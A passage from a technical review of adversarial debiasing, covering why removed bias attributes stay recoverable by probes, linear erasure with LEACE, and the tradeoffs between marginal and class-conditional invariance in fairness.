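Many researchers now start from a *foundation model*, a large backbone that someone else has pretrained, and leave it frozen. They can then remove scanner information only from the features it produces. Rahbar did this for brain scans with the linear method from *Null It Out*. The removal didn't harm predictions of a single label per scan, but it damaged segmentation. Rahbar also found that an untrained copy of the network encoded the site as strongly as the pretrained ones, so pretraining wasn't the source of that information.

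Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, studied why frozen features work poorly on new datasets. They took 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets and computed eight sets of features for each, most of them from pretrained networks. The task was to identify each scan as one of four common MRI types, so chance accuracy was 25%. Within a single dataset, average accuracy was 84% to 97%. When they trained the classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, accuracy was only 44% to 72%.

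Luu and Tuchinov found that the way the features encode scan type explained accuracy on new datasets better than dataset information did. A classifier could identify the source dataset from the features with 84% to 95% accuracy, but 3DINO, the model whose features revealed the dataset most clearly, also had the highest accuracy on new datasets. If two scan types differ mainly in one feature in the first dataset and in another feature in the second, a scan-type classifier trained on the first will fail on the second, even though the types are easy to tell apart in both. The more a dataset's differences between scan types resembled those in the training datasets, the better the classifier did on it.

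Luu and Tuchinov then tried four ways of removing the dataset information, including adversarial training with gradient reversal. None of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved accuracy on new datasets, and most lowered it. With adversarial training, 3DINO's accuracy fell from 72% to 51%. Their explanation is that the feature directions that distinguish the datasets also contain information about the scan type, so removing the dataset information damages the scan-type information too.

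JLU might still work on the same data. The adversarial method trained only a small network on top of the frozen features, and afterwards a classifier could still identify the dataset with 72% to 90% accuracy. JLU trains the backbone on the task and the confusion loss together, so the backbone could learn to encode the scan type in the same way for every dataset. Luu and Tuchinov recommend adapting the backbone itself, using labelled scans from the new dataset.

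## How much bias information stays in the features

The features may still contain information about the attribute even when the bias head predicts it no better than chance. The backbone may only have rearranged the information into a form that this head can't use. To check, researchers freeze the backbone and train a new classifier, called a *probe*, on its features.

### A head at chance and a perfect probe

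Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of young women, old women, young men and old men, and the backbone outputs two features for each face:

| Face | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Old woman | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Young man | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Old man | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Feature 1 gives the age group, so a task head can predict age perfectly. Both features average zero for women and for men, so a single-layer gender head minimizes cross-entropy by outputting an even split for every face. A straight line can put three of the four groups on the correct side, but confident mistakes on the fourth add more to the loss than the correct answers remove. With an even split, the confusion loss is at its minimum of 0.693 and passes no gradient to the backbone.

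Gender still determines whether the two features agree, a pattern known as exclusive-or. A probe with a small hidden layer can learn this pattern and identify the gender of every face. A bias head with a hidden layer would detect it too, but could still miss a more complicated pattern, such as whether the number of positive features out of thirty is even.

A probe may detect bias that the bias head missed, even if both have the same architecture and therefore the same capacity. The probe trains on fixed features, while the head can fall behind as the features change during training.

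### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on tweets to predict either whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions first.

The bias attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over). The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and choice of words, so they partly reflect dialect. The gender and age labels came from manual checks of 436 users' LinkedIn profiles. Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets, and a further 10,000 served as a development set. Every label and attribute was evenly balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%.

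The backbone was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. The task head and the bias head each had one hidden layer. Elazar and Goldberg used gradient reversal to train the backbone against the bias head. They then froze the backbone and trained a probe with the same architecture as the bias head on the same tweets. The table compares networks trained without and with a bias head.

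| Task and attribute | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

Adversarial training reduced the probe's advantage over chance by 59% for race in the sentiment network, and by only 16% for gender. The remaining signal is too large to be noise, since with 10,000 tweets an accuracy of 56.0% is 12 standard errors above chance. The bias heads alone would have made the removal look successful, because their accuracies were all within four points of 50%, and the one for race in the sentiment network was 49.0%.

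Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the backbone and the bias head had overfitted, removing the attribute from the training tweets but not from others. They trained new probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the features of the training tweets still contained the attributes. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe for race reached 59.7%, so the original 56.0% was an underestimate. Limited capacity can't explain why the probe did better than the bias head, because both had the same architecture. The most likely cause is that the bias head had to learn from features that kept changing.

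Some of the leakage came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and looked for tweets on which at least nine of the ten probes predicted the author's race correctly. These tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes split evenly. A rare word gets few updates during training, perhaps too few for the network to stop associating it with one group. But more of the leakage came from the LSTM than from the word vectors. When Elazar and Goldberg combined the LSTM of an unprotected network with the word vectors of a protected one, probe accuracy was 67.8%. With a protected LSTM and unprotected word vectors, it was 59.3%.

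### Larger heads, higher weights and ensembles

Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways to strengthen the bias head. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000, changed the weight λ on the reversed gradient from its default of 1, and trained against two, three or five heads with different random starting weights. The table gives the lowest probe accuracy for each method and the setting that achieved it.

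| Bias head | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2% (5,000 units) | 55.4% (8,000 units) | 54.3% (500 units) |
| Different weight | 56.8% (λ = 0.5) | 54.9% (λ = 1.5) | 53.2% (λ = 5) |
| Ensemble | 54.8% (5 heads) | 54.1% (5 heads) | 55.7% (5 heads) |

Each entry is the best of several settings, which favors the remedies, but none of them brought a probe down to chance. No remedy was best for all three attributes. Larger heads and other weights didn't help with race, and an ensemble of two heads made the leakage slightly worse (57.4%).

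Stronger pressure also made training less stable. With λ = 5, the sentiment network never learned its task, and the mention network's accuracy in the age experiment fell from 72.5% to 69.0%. With ten heads, the network could not learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the head's weights at intervals, training the head for a while before it affected the backbone, adding hidden layers, and adding dropout (randomly switching off units). Neither these changes nor combinations of the three main remedies did better.

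The remedies were even less reliable when the attribute was correlated with the label. Elazar and Goldberg built a version of the sentiment data in which race was unevenly divided between positive and negative tweets, but kept the probe's data balanced so that the probe couldn't score well by detecting sentiment. The probe scored 73.5% without a bias head and 60.6% with the standard one. It scored between 63.8% and 69.4% with larger heads, and 58.6% with five heads.

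An ensemble would probably do little for JLU with single-layer heads. The cross-entropy of such a head is convex, so it has no separate local minima, and heads trained to completion on the same data make essentially the same predictions whatever their starting weights. Five copies would then give the backbone roughly the same gradient as one. The heads in the tweet experiment had hidden layers, so they could learn different patterns.

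Gradient reversal and the confusion loss also behave differently near an even split, so these figures may not carry over to JLU. Dinsdale and colleagues came closer to testing the confusion loss. They kept training the scanner head on frozen features, and its accuracy ended near chance. Freezing the features avoids the problem of changing features, but this tests only one kind of classifier.

### Probes on newer models

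Studies from 2026 have found the same gap in other kinds of data, again with gradient reversal. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate the age of mice from gene activity. The bias attributes were sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. The bias head had several layers and got five updates for every two adversarial updates of the backbone, which should have helped it keep up with changes in the features.

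During training, the correlation between the bias head's predictions and the true attributes fell. Yet a logistic regression (a single-layer classifier) trained afterwards on the frozen features still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Paul and colleagues compared this probe with one trained on shuffled labels to estimate chance accuracy. A stronger adversarial weight usually lowered the probe's accuracy, though not steadily.

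They suggest that the bias head may have had too little capacity, or that some attributes were correlated with age. Limited capacity doesn't fit well, because a simpler probe succeeded where the head failed. A correlation with age is more plausible, since the backbone then can't discard all information about the attribute and still predict age well. The head may also have failed to keep up with changes in the features, despite its extra updates.

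The results for voices depend more on the attribute. Olijslager, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a network on recordings of 11,209 people to produce features that identify a speaker, in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*. They added bias heads for gender, age group and accent, and varied the adversarial weight from 0.2 to 5. The table compares probe accuracy without bias heads to probe accuracy with them at the highest weight.

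| Attribute | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 classes) | 89.7% → 67.5% | 91.0% → 70.0% |
| Age (3 classes) | 37.9% → 37.4% | 44.8% → 47.3% |
| Accent (5 classes) | 26.3% → 15.9% | 30.3% → 41.1% |

Gender became much harder to predict from the features, while age was about as easy to predict as before. For accent, the linear probe got worse but the nonlinear one improved, so with linear probes alone, debiasing would have seemed to work. Debiasing also made the features much worse for deciding whether two recordings came from the same speaker. The AUROC for this task fell from 0.830 to 0.621 as the weight rose from 0.2 to 5.

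It is hard to tell from these accuracies how much information the features hold, because the classes were unequal. About 80% of the speakers were men, so always guessing "man" would be more accurate than both gender probes at the highest weight. Age and accent accuracies were below the share of the largest class even before debiasing. The study is therefore better evidence that the bias heads failed to lower those two accuracies than that the features held much information about age or accent. Its gender results for weights of 0.2 and 0.5 are also identical to the validation and test results without bias heads, which looks like a copying error.

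Adversarial debiasing may remove bias information from only one of the vectors that a network produces. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters to summarise hospital stays. They attached a bias head, which predicted the patient's recorded race, to the vector at the last word of the input. Afterwards, probes predicted race from that vector at close to the chance level, which is 20% for five groups. But race remained much easier to predict from another vector, the average over all the words of the input, which systems often store for search.

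### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes linear information with a formula instead of a training loop. It works on finished features and needs attribute labels only to fit the formula. For a feature vector z, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

r(z) = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

where μ is the average feature vector and Σ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. P keeps only the direction in which the averages of the two groups differ, and Σ^(1/2) converts that component back to the original scale. Subtracting it gives both groups the same average features. On the data used to fit the formula, no linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex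 loss. Among all transformations that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift, LEACE achieves this with the smallest mean squared change to the features.

LEACE guarantees nothing about nonlinear classifiers. In the example with four groups of faces, women and men already have the same average features, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear probe would still tell them apart every time. LEACE also gives no guarantee within a class. Among the young faces, feature 2 is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so even a linear probe can separate them.

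On new data, the two averages will differ slightly, and the difference tends to be larger when there are many features and few examples. He and colleagues point out that testing a linear probe on the fitting data is pointless, because its AUROC there is 0.5 by construction.

When JLU uses single-layer heads and inverse-frequency class weights, an ideal head outputs an even split for every input exactly when all the groups have the same average features. Minimising the confusion loss therefore guarantees only equal averages on the training data, as LEACE does. The backbone may remove more bias information in practice, but only a probe can show whether it did.

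### Erasing sex from chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tried to remove patients' sex from features that detect disease in chest X-rays. They first used gradient reversal, in a standard version and one adapted to each class, at eight adversarial strengths with five seeds. Neither version worked, since probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for ordinarily trained networks.

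They then compared many other methods on one finding, edema (fluid in the lungs), in 51 configurations. The next table gives each method's range across its configurations. The last column counts the configurations that met a strict criterion for being close to chance.

| Method | Edema AUROC | Sex probe AUROC | Met criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 | 0 of 1 |
| Small added network, task loss only | 0.833 | 0.554–0.803 | 0 of 3 |
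| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 | 0 of 2 |
| LEACE on random nonlinear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 | 0 of 3 |
| LEOPARD | 0.829–0.834 | 0.834–0.876 | 0 of 3 |
| Gaussian moment transport | 0.832–0.839 | 0.650–0.853 | 0 of 2 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.834–0.836 | 0.610–0.758 | 0 of 3 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 | 0 of 6 |
| Ensemble of adversaries | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 | 1 of 3 |
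| MMD penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 | 1 of 5 |
| HSIC penalty | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 | 1 of 5 |
| Variational bottleneck with MMD | 0.804–0.806 | 0.502–0.536 | 3 of 3 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 | 3 of 3 |
| Constant output | 0.500 | 0.502 | 1 of 1 |

Most methods left sex easy to predict from the features, and those that brought prediction close to chance made the network worse at detecting edema. MMD and HSIC, two penalties on the statistical dependence between the features and sex, met the criterion only when the representation consisted of just two numbers. The variational bottleneck adds random noise to the features. A single noisy copy of the features met the criterion, but probes recovered sex from the average features or from several noisy copies of the same image's features.

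The LEACE results show how much the choice of probe matters. LEACE alone left the probe score as high as with no removal. When Parikh and colleagues expanded the features with random nonlinear functions before applying LEACE, linear probes scored close to chance, but nonlinear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.91.

The second row of the table is a useful control. A small network added on top of the features, trained only to detect edema, lowered the probe score to between 0.554 and 0.803, even though its loss had no term for removing information about sex. Passing the features through a small network evidently discards much of what the task doesn't need. A removal method should be compared with this kind of compression as well as with the original network.

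Parikh and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show a general failure of these methods. It used one seed, one dataset and settings they chose, so small differences between rows mean little. In their main experiments, which used three seeds, normalizing flows (exactly invertible networks) lowered the strongest sex probe's score for edema from 0.98 to about 0.60, while the edema AUROC fell by only about 0.005.

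### Auditing a debiased backbone

An audit of the film-star age network would start by listing the vectors that anyone might use later. Besides the 4,096 features from fc7, these could include the output of conv5 and the age prediction. The prediction can contain much less bias information than the features. In the edema networks with ordinary training, the strongest probe predicted sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.98, but only 0.61 from the risk score among patients with the same label.

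The probes need their own data. He and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients for testing and divide the rest into two parts, a larger one to fit the eraser and train the task classifiers, and a smaller one to train the probes. All images of a patient stay in the same part, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising individuals. For the film stars, this means splitting by actor. Reusing the backbone's training images can make removal look better than it is, as the tweet experiment showed.

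Several kinds of fresh probe should then be trained on each vector. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and three neural networks, and reported the highest AUROC. Choosing the best probe on separate validation data, as He and colleagues do, keeps a lucky test result from exaggerating the leakage. Standardising each feature first helps ensure that a probe doesn't fail merely because the backbone has shrunk the features. Training the same probes on the baseline's features shows how much information there was to remove, and training probes on shuffled labels shows chance performance. If the groups differ in size, AUROC or balanced accuracy (accuracy calculated for each group, then averaged) is easier to interpret than plain accuracy.

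The whole procedure, including backbone training, should be repeated with several seeds. With the strongest flows for edema, the probe score averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.04 over three seeds. A score near 0.5 also needs a confidence interval. When Parikh and colleagues tested how well the risk score revealed sex within each class, they required the upper end of the interval to be at most 0.55. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), all three runs scored between 0.51 and 0.52 but failed because their intervals reached almost 0.56.

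Leakage also depends on which checkpoint is used. Liu and colleagues found that it did not change steadily over training, so they chose the checkpoint using a linear probe on validation data and kept a nonlinear probe for the final evaluation.

The last check is to repeat the probes within each class, for example among actors in the same age band, because a probe can score low over all the data but high within a class. In Dutch census data, where the label was a high-level occupation, Parikh and colleagues made the overall distributions of the features for women and men nearly identical, and the strongest sex probe scored 0.52. Among people with the same label, it scored 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 for ordinary training. Matching the overall distributions had kept the features different for women and men with the same occupation level. Each class needs its own score, since an average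 can hide a class in which the probe does well. Each class also needs enough examples, and for their X-ray data, He and colleagues required at least 20 test images from each group in every class.

Within-class scores also show whether the features contain information about the attribute beyond what the label provides. In He and colleagues' X-ray data, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.89. After LEACE, a probe on all the images scored below that level, even though probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that when the label and the attribute are correlated, the features cannot satisfy the linear guarantee both overall and within each class unless they lose their linear information about the label.

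## What is lost when the bias is correlated with the label

In the film-star pictures, age is correlated with gender, so a backbone that removed all information about gender would also have to discard some information about age.

### Two kinds of invariance

*Marginal invariance* means that the features Z have the same distribution for every value of the bias attribute A, written Z ⊥ A. *Class-conditional invariance* requires this only among inputs that share a label Y, written Z ⊥ A | Y. For the age network, marginal invariance means that women's features have the same overall distribution as men's. Class-conditional invariance requires the distributions to match only between women and men of the same age, so the overall distributions can differ because the women are younger.

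With a binary label, features can satisfy both conditions only if the label and the attribute are independent or the features say nothing about the label. Let b₀ and b₁ be the proportions of positive labels in the two groups. Under class-conditional invariance, the feature distribution in group a is

bₐ p(z|Y=1) + (1 − bₐ) p(z|Y=0)

If b₀ and b₁ differ, the two groups can have the same mixture only when p(z|Y=1) = p(z|Y=0).

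The standard confusion loss encourages marginal invariance. The bias head receives only the features, and its target is an even split for every image, whatever the label. The Jensen argument shows that, with an ideal head, the loss is lowest when the features are independent of the attribute across the whole bias dataset. This conflicts with estimating age when age and gender are correlated, as they are in the film-star pictures from which Alvi and colleagues took both labels. There would be no conflict if the dataset had equal numbers of women and men at every age.

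Parikh and colleagues point out that each kind of invariance implies a well-known fairness criterion. Marginal invariance implies *demographic parity*, meaning that the proportion of positive predictions is the same in every group. Class-conditional invariance implies *equalized odds*, meaning that every group has the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate.

### A lower bound on the errors

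Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, showed what demographic parity costs when the groups have different label frequencies. Under marginal invariance, any head predicts "positive" for the same proportion r of both groups. The error rate eₐ in group a is then at least |bₐ − r|. If 60% of a group are positive and the head calls only 20% positive, for example, it must be wrong about at least 40% of the group. Adding the two error rates and applying the triangle inequality gives

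e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − r| + |b₁ − r| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

Suppose 20% of one group and 60% of the other are positive, and the head predicts positive at the same rate r in both groups. The two groups' error rates add up to at least 40%, even if every image shows its label perfectly. With r = 20%, the head could be right about everyone in the first group but would be wrong about at least 40% of the second. With r = 40%, it would be wrong about at least 20% of each group.

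The bound does not depend on group sizes, so the loss can be hard to see in overall accuracy. If the second group made up a tenth of the population and all the errors were in that group, overall accuracy could still be 96%.

The bound is weaker when training removes only some of the attribute information. If the proportions of positive predictions differ by g, the same argument gives e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − g. In the example, a gap of 0.1 would lower the minimum from 0.4 to 0.3. Some of the accuracy that debiased networks retain may come from attribute information that the training failed to remove.

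Equalized odds has no such minimum. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends equalized odds, along with equal overall error rates, as an alternative to demographic parity when label frequencies differ between groups. A perfect classifier makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies both criteria.

### The extreme-bias test again

The conflict is greatest in the 2018 experiment by Alvi and colleagues that trained gender classifiers only on young women and old men. Because everyone young is a woman and everyone old is a man, the label frequencies of the two age groups differ by 1. Under marginal invariance, the error rates for the two groups would therefore add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing, and the features would carry no information about gender in the training data. Yet the network reached 86% accuracy on the balanced test set.

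One explanation is that JLU removed age incompletely, but if it barely suppressed age, the gain of 16 points is hard to explain. Suppose for simplicity that the age head only distinguished young from old. On the skewed pictures, its labels would coincide with those of the gender head, and the two heads would learn the same weights. The backbone would then minimise the head's cross-entropy and confusion loss together, and the earlier calculation for α = 0.1 gives p ≈ 0.95. At that value the backbone would barely suppress age, so the shortcut would survive as well.

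The other explanation is that the age head learned from a wider set of faces, which JLU allows. If that set included young men and old women, the backbone could remove information about age while keeping information about gender. This explanation fits the improvement better, though the paper doesn't confirm it.

In *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which all dogs had light fur and all cats had dark fur, and every attribute label came from this skewed set. Because the two binary labels, species and fur color, always coincided, nothing in the data indicated which one the network should learn. On a balanced test set, the baseline scored 62.7%, and five debiasing methods scored between 59.0% and 61.7%.

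### The two kinds of invariance in practice

Parikh and colleagues compared marginal and class-conditional invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They used normalizing flows rather than a confusion loss. To increase the difference in label frequencies between groups, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them. Each cell in the table lists the three-seed averages for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order.

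| Data | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
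| Edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch census data. Marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. To predict a high-level occupation equally often for women and men, the network had to miss more true cases in one group or raise more false alarms in the other. Class-conditional invariance kept the AUROC at 0.89 and slightly reduced the equalized-odds gap.

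Although marginal invariance can make error rates less equal, it narrowed the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The X-ray networks lost only 0.01 in AUROC, but probes predicted sex better from their features than from the Dutch network's, so the X-ray networks were further from invariance. Class-conditional invariance narrowed the gap everywhere except on Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 rows.

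### When label frequencies change

Label frequencies often change after a debiased network is trained, as when a network trained on skewed pictures is tested on a balanced set. Parikh and colleagues show that class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change but marginal invariance doesn't, provided that the distribution of inputs for each combination of label and group stays the same.

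A disease classifier might flag 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second are ill, it flags 24% of the first and 52% of the second. If the disease rate later becomes 40% in both groups, it flags 38% of each. The true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, but the proportion of positive predictions changes with the proportion of people who are ill. A network that had achieved marginal invariance at one pair of disease rates would therefore lose it at another.

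Parikh and colleagues tested this by training networks on data with equal label frequencies, then increasing the difference between those frequencies. Under marginal invariance, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap stayed small (0.05 to 0.03), while the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

The first drawback of class-conditional invariance is that positive predictions can be correct more often in one group than in another. In the disease example, where 20% of the first group and 60% of the second are ill, 67% of flagged patients in the first group are ill, compared with 92% in the second. On the Adult data, the gap between the groups in the proportion of correct positive predictions was 0.18 with ordinary training, 0.40 with class-conditional invariance and 0.49 with marginal invariance.

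Adversarial debiasing can also erase real differences within a class. If most ill women are at an early stage of the disease and most ill men at an advanced stage, the backbone can give the two groups the same features only by removing information about the stage.

JLU would also lose a practical advantage, the ability to use a separate dataset for each attribute. The training loop would have to compare women and men of the same age, so every picture in the gender dataset would need an age label as well.

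### Why a bias head uses task features

A real bias head, unlike the ideal one assumed so far, can cause further damage by relying on features that belong to the task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the attribute's own features are enough to predict it perfectly.

Their argument concerns the *margin*, the distance from a linear classifier's decision boundary to the nearest training example. When the classes are separable, training with cross-entropy gradually approaches the classifier with the largest margin. Suppose one feature tracks gender and another tracks age:

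| Face | Gender feature | Age feature |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman | +1 | +1 |
| Old man | −1 | −1 |
| Old woman | +3 | −1 |
| Young man | −3 | +1 |

The gender feature alone classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. But a head that weights both features equally has a margin of √2, about 1.41, because age also helps separate the young women and old men nearest the boundary. This is the largest possible margin, so the gender head relies on age as much as on gender.

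Removing the direction that this head uses would damage the age information. Projecting the features onto the line perpendicular to that direction makes both features zero for every young woman and every old man. An age head could then no longer tell these two groups apart, even though their original age features were opposite.

*Null It Out* removes an attribute by training a linear classifier for it, projecting out the classifier's direction and repeating. Kumar and colleagues applied the method to text classifiers they had trained to ignore the attribute, so removal should have changed nothing. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "no" or "never". After enough rounds, task accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever the label and attribute were correlated. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%.

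Stopping the removal early was not a safe remedy. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the attribute to be removed was sentence length. When accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the removal. The projection had mixed length into the features the task classifier used.

JLU is less likely to destroy the task features completely, because the task loss pushes the backbone to keep them. Kumar and colleagues prove that adversarial training can fail in a different way, assuming a linear layer trained on frozen features. This layer can retain the attribute's features even when the bias head is no more accurate than if those features had been cleanly removed. Training can favour keeping these features because they give the task head a larger margin.

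Their experiments with adversarial training are consistent with this. They measured how much worse a classifier did on bias-conflicting examples than one trained without the shortcut. On the contradiction task, adversarial training reduced this shortfall, but much of it remained. On the tweets and the synthetic task, it did not reduce the shortfall significantly. When they started from a classifier that ignored the attribute, adversarial training made it start using the attribute.

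The bias head's accuracy on the contradiction task also levelled off well above 50%, and the stronger the correlation, the higher it stayed. If the label and attribute agree for 80% of examples, features that reveal only the label still predict the attribute with 80% accuracy. An even split is then the wrong target, because the head can reach it only if the backbone discards information about the label.

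### Conditioning on the label

Reimers and colleagues avoid this conflict by penalising dependence between the features and the attribute only among images with the same label. They argue that a perfect classifier outputs the label, so its output is correlated with the attribute if the label is correlated with it in training. A penalty on that correlation therefore penalises the perfect classifier. Among images with the same label, however, the output is constant and cannot depend on the attribute. Their formal proof covers the case where all the relations are linear.

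They tried three measures of conditional dependence, based on mutual information, HSIC and correlation. Their first test used tiny pictures in which every training cross was green and every square violet, while shape and colour were independent in the test set. On the shape-recognition task, the baseline scored 81.9%, four earlier adversarial methods scored between 73.6% and 77.1%, and the three conditional versions scored between 84.0% and 85.4%. Conditioning made the largest difference for mutual information, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 84.0%. The conditional penalty ignores the colour difference between crosses and squares, so any benefit must have come from colour variation within each shape.

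The experiment on cats and dogs varied the percentage of dogs with dark fur, and the same percentage of cats had light fur. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set, averaged over three runs.

| Dark-furred dogs | Baseline | HSIC, unconditional | HSIC, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
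| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

Conditioning clearly beat the unconditional penalty when the bias was strong but incomplete. Its gain over the baseline was much smaller, at most 1.8 points. In these experiments, the main benefit of conditioning was that it prevented debiasing from doing harm.

Reimers and colleagues didn't test the confusion loss. A simple conditional version of JLU would have a separate gender head for each age band, with inverse-frequency weights calculated within that band. Giving a single bias head the label as an extra input may not be enough, since one of the four earlier methods did this and scored below the baseline on both versions of the shape-and-colour task.

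### Reweighting before imposing invariance

Another repair keeps marginal invariance but first removes the correlation from the training data. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, weight each example with label y and attribute a by

u(y, a) = P(y) P(a) / P(y, a)

Suppose 100 film stars include 45 young women, 45 old men, 5 old women and 5 young men. Each young woman and old man gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and each old woman and young man gets a weight of 0.25/0.05, or 5. All four groups then count equally. Age and gender are therefore independent in the weighted data, so features can reveal age perfectly and still satisfy marginal invariance.

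The inverse-frequency weights in JLU make women and men count equally overall, but the women are still younger than the men, so gender and age stay correlated. The weights of Makar and colleagues require both labels for every picture and at least some examples of every combination of labels. In the extreme-bias test, there were no old women or young men to weight.

Makar and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the attribute. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They combined the weights with an MMD penalty, which measures the difference between the feature distributions of women and men. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five train/test splits.

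| Training | Same correlation at test | No correlation at test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Class-conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Combining the weights with the penalty worked best once the correlation disappeared. The weights alone gave a good classifier under the original correlation, but its performance then dropped much more than the combination's. Large weights on a few examples make training noisy, and the penalty reduces this noise.

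The class-conditional penalty did worse than the theory suggests. Makar and colleagues suspect that it is hard to estimate in small batches, because it has to compare women and men separately within each class. In the film-star example, a batch of 32 pictures would contain only one or two old women. This problem would also affect a conditional bias head.

### Which independence to demand

The right condition depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a more basic goal called *counterfactual invariance*, which means that a prediction should stay the same when only the attribute and its effects change. They work out which statistical independence this goal implies in ordinary data, because nobody can observe the same person as both a woman and a man.

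If the label causes the input, as when age shapes a face or a disease changes an X-ray, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy the class-conditional form. If the input causes the label, the required form depends on the source of the correlation between the bias and the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting from a review's text how many readers will vote it helpful, without relying on whether the review is positive. Book reviews may be both more positive and more often voted helpful than other reviews. When a common cause like this produces the correlation, the predictor must satisfy the marginal form. When the correlation is purely spurious and comes from how people selected the data, the predictor must satisfy the class-conditional form.

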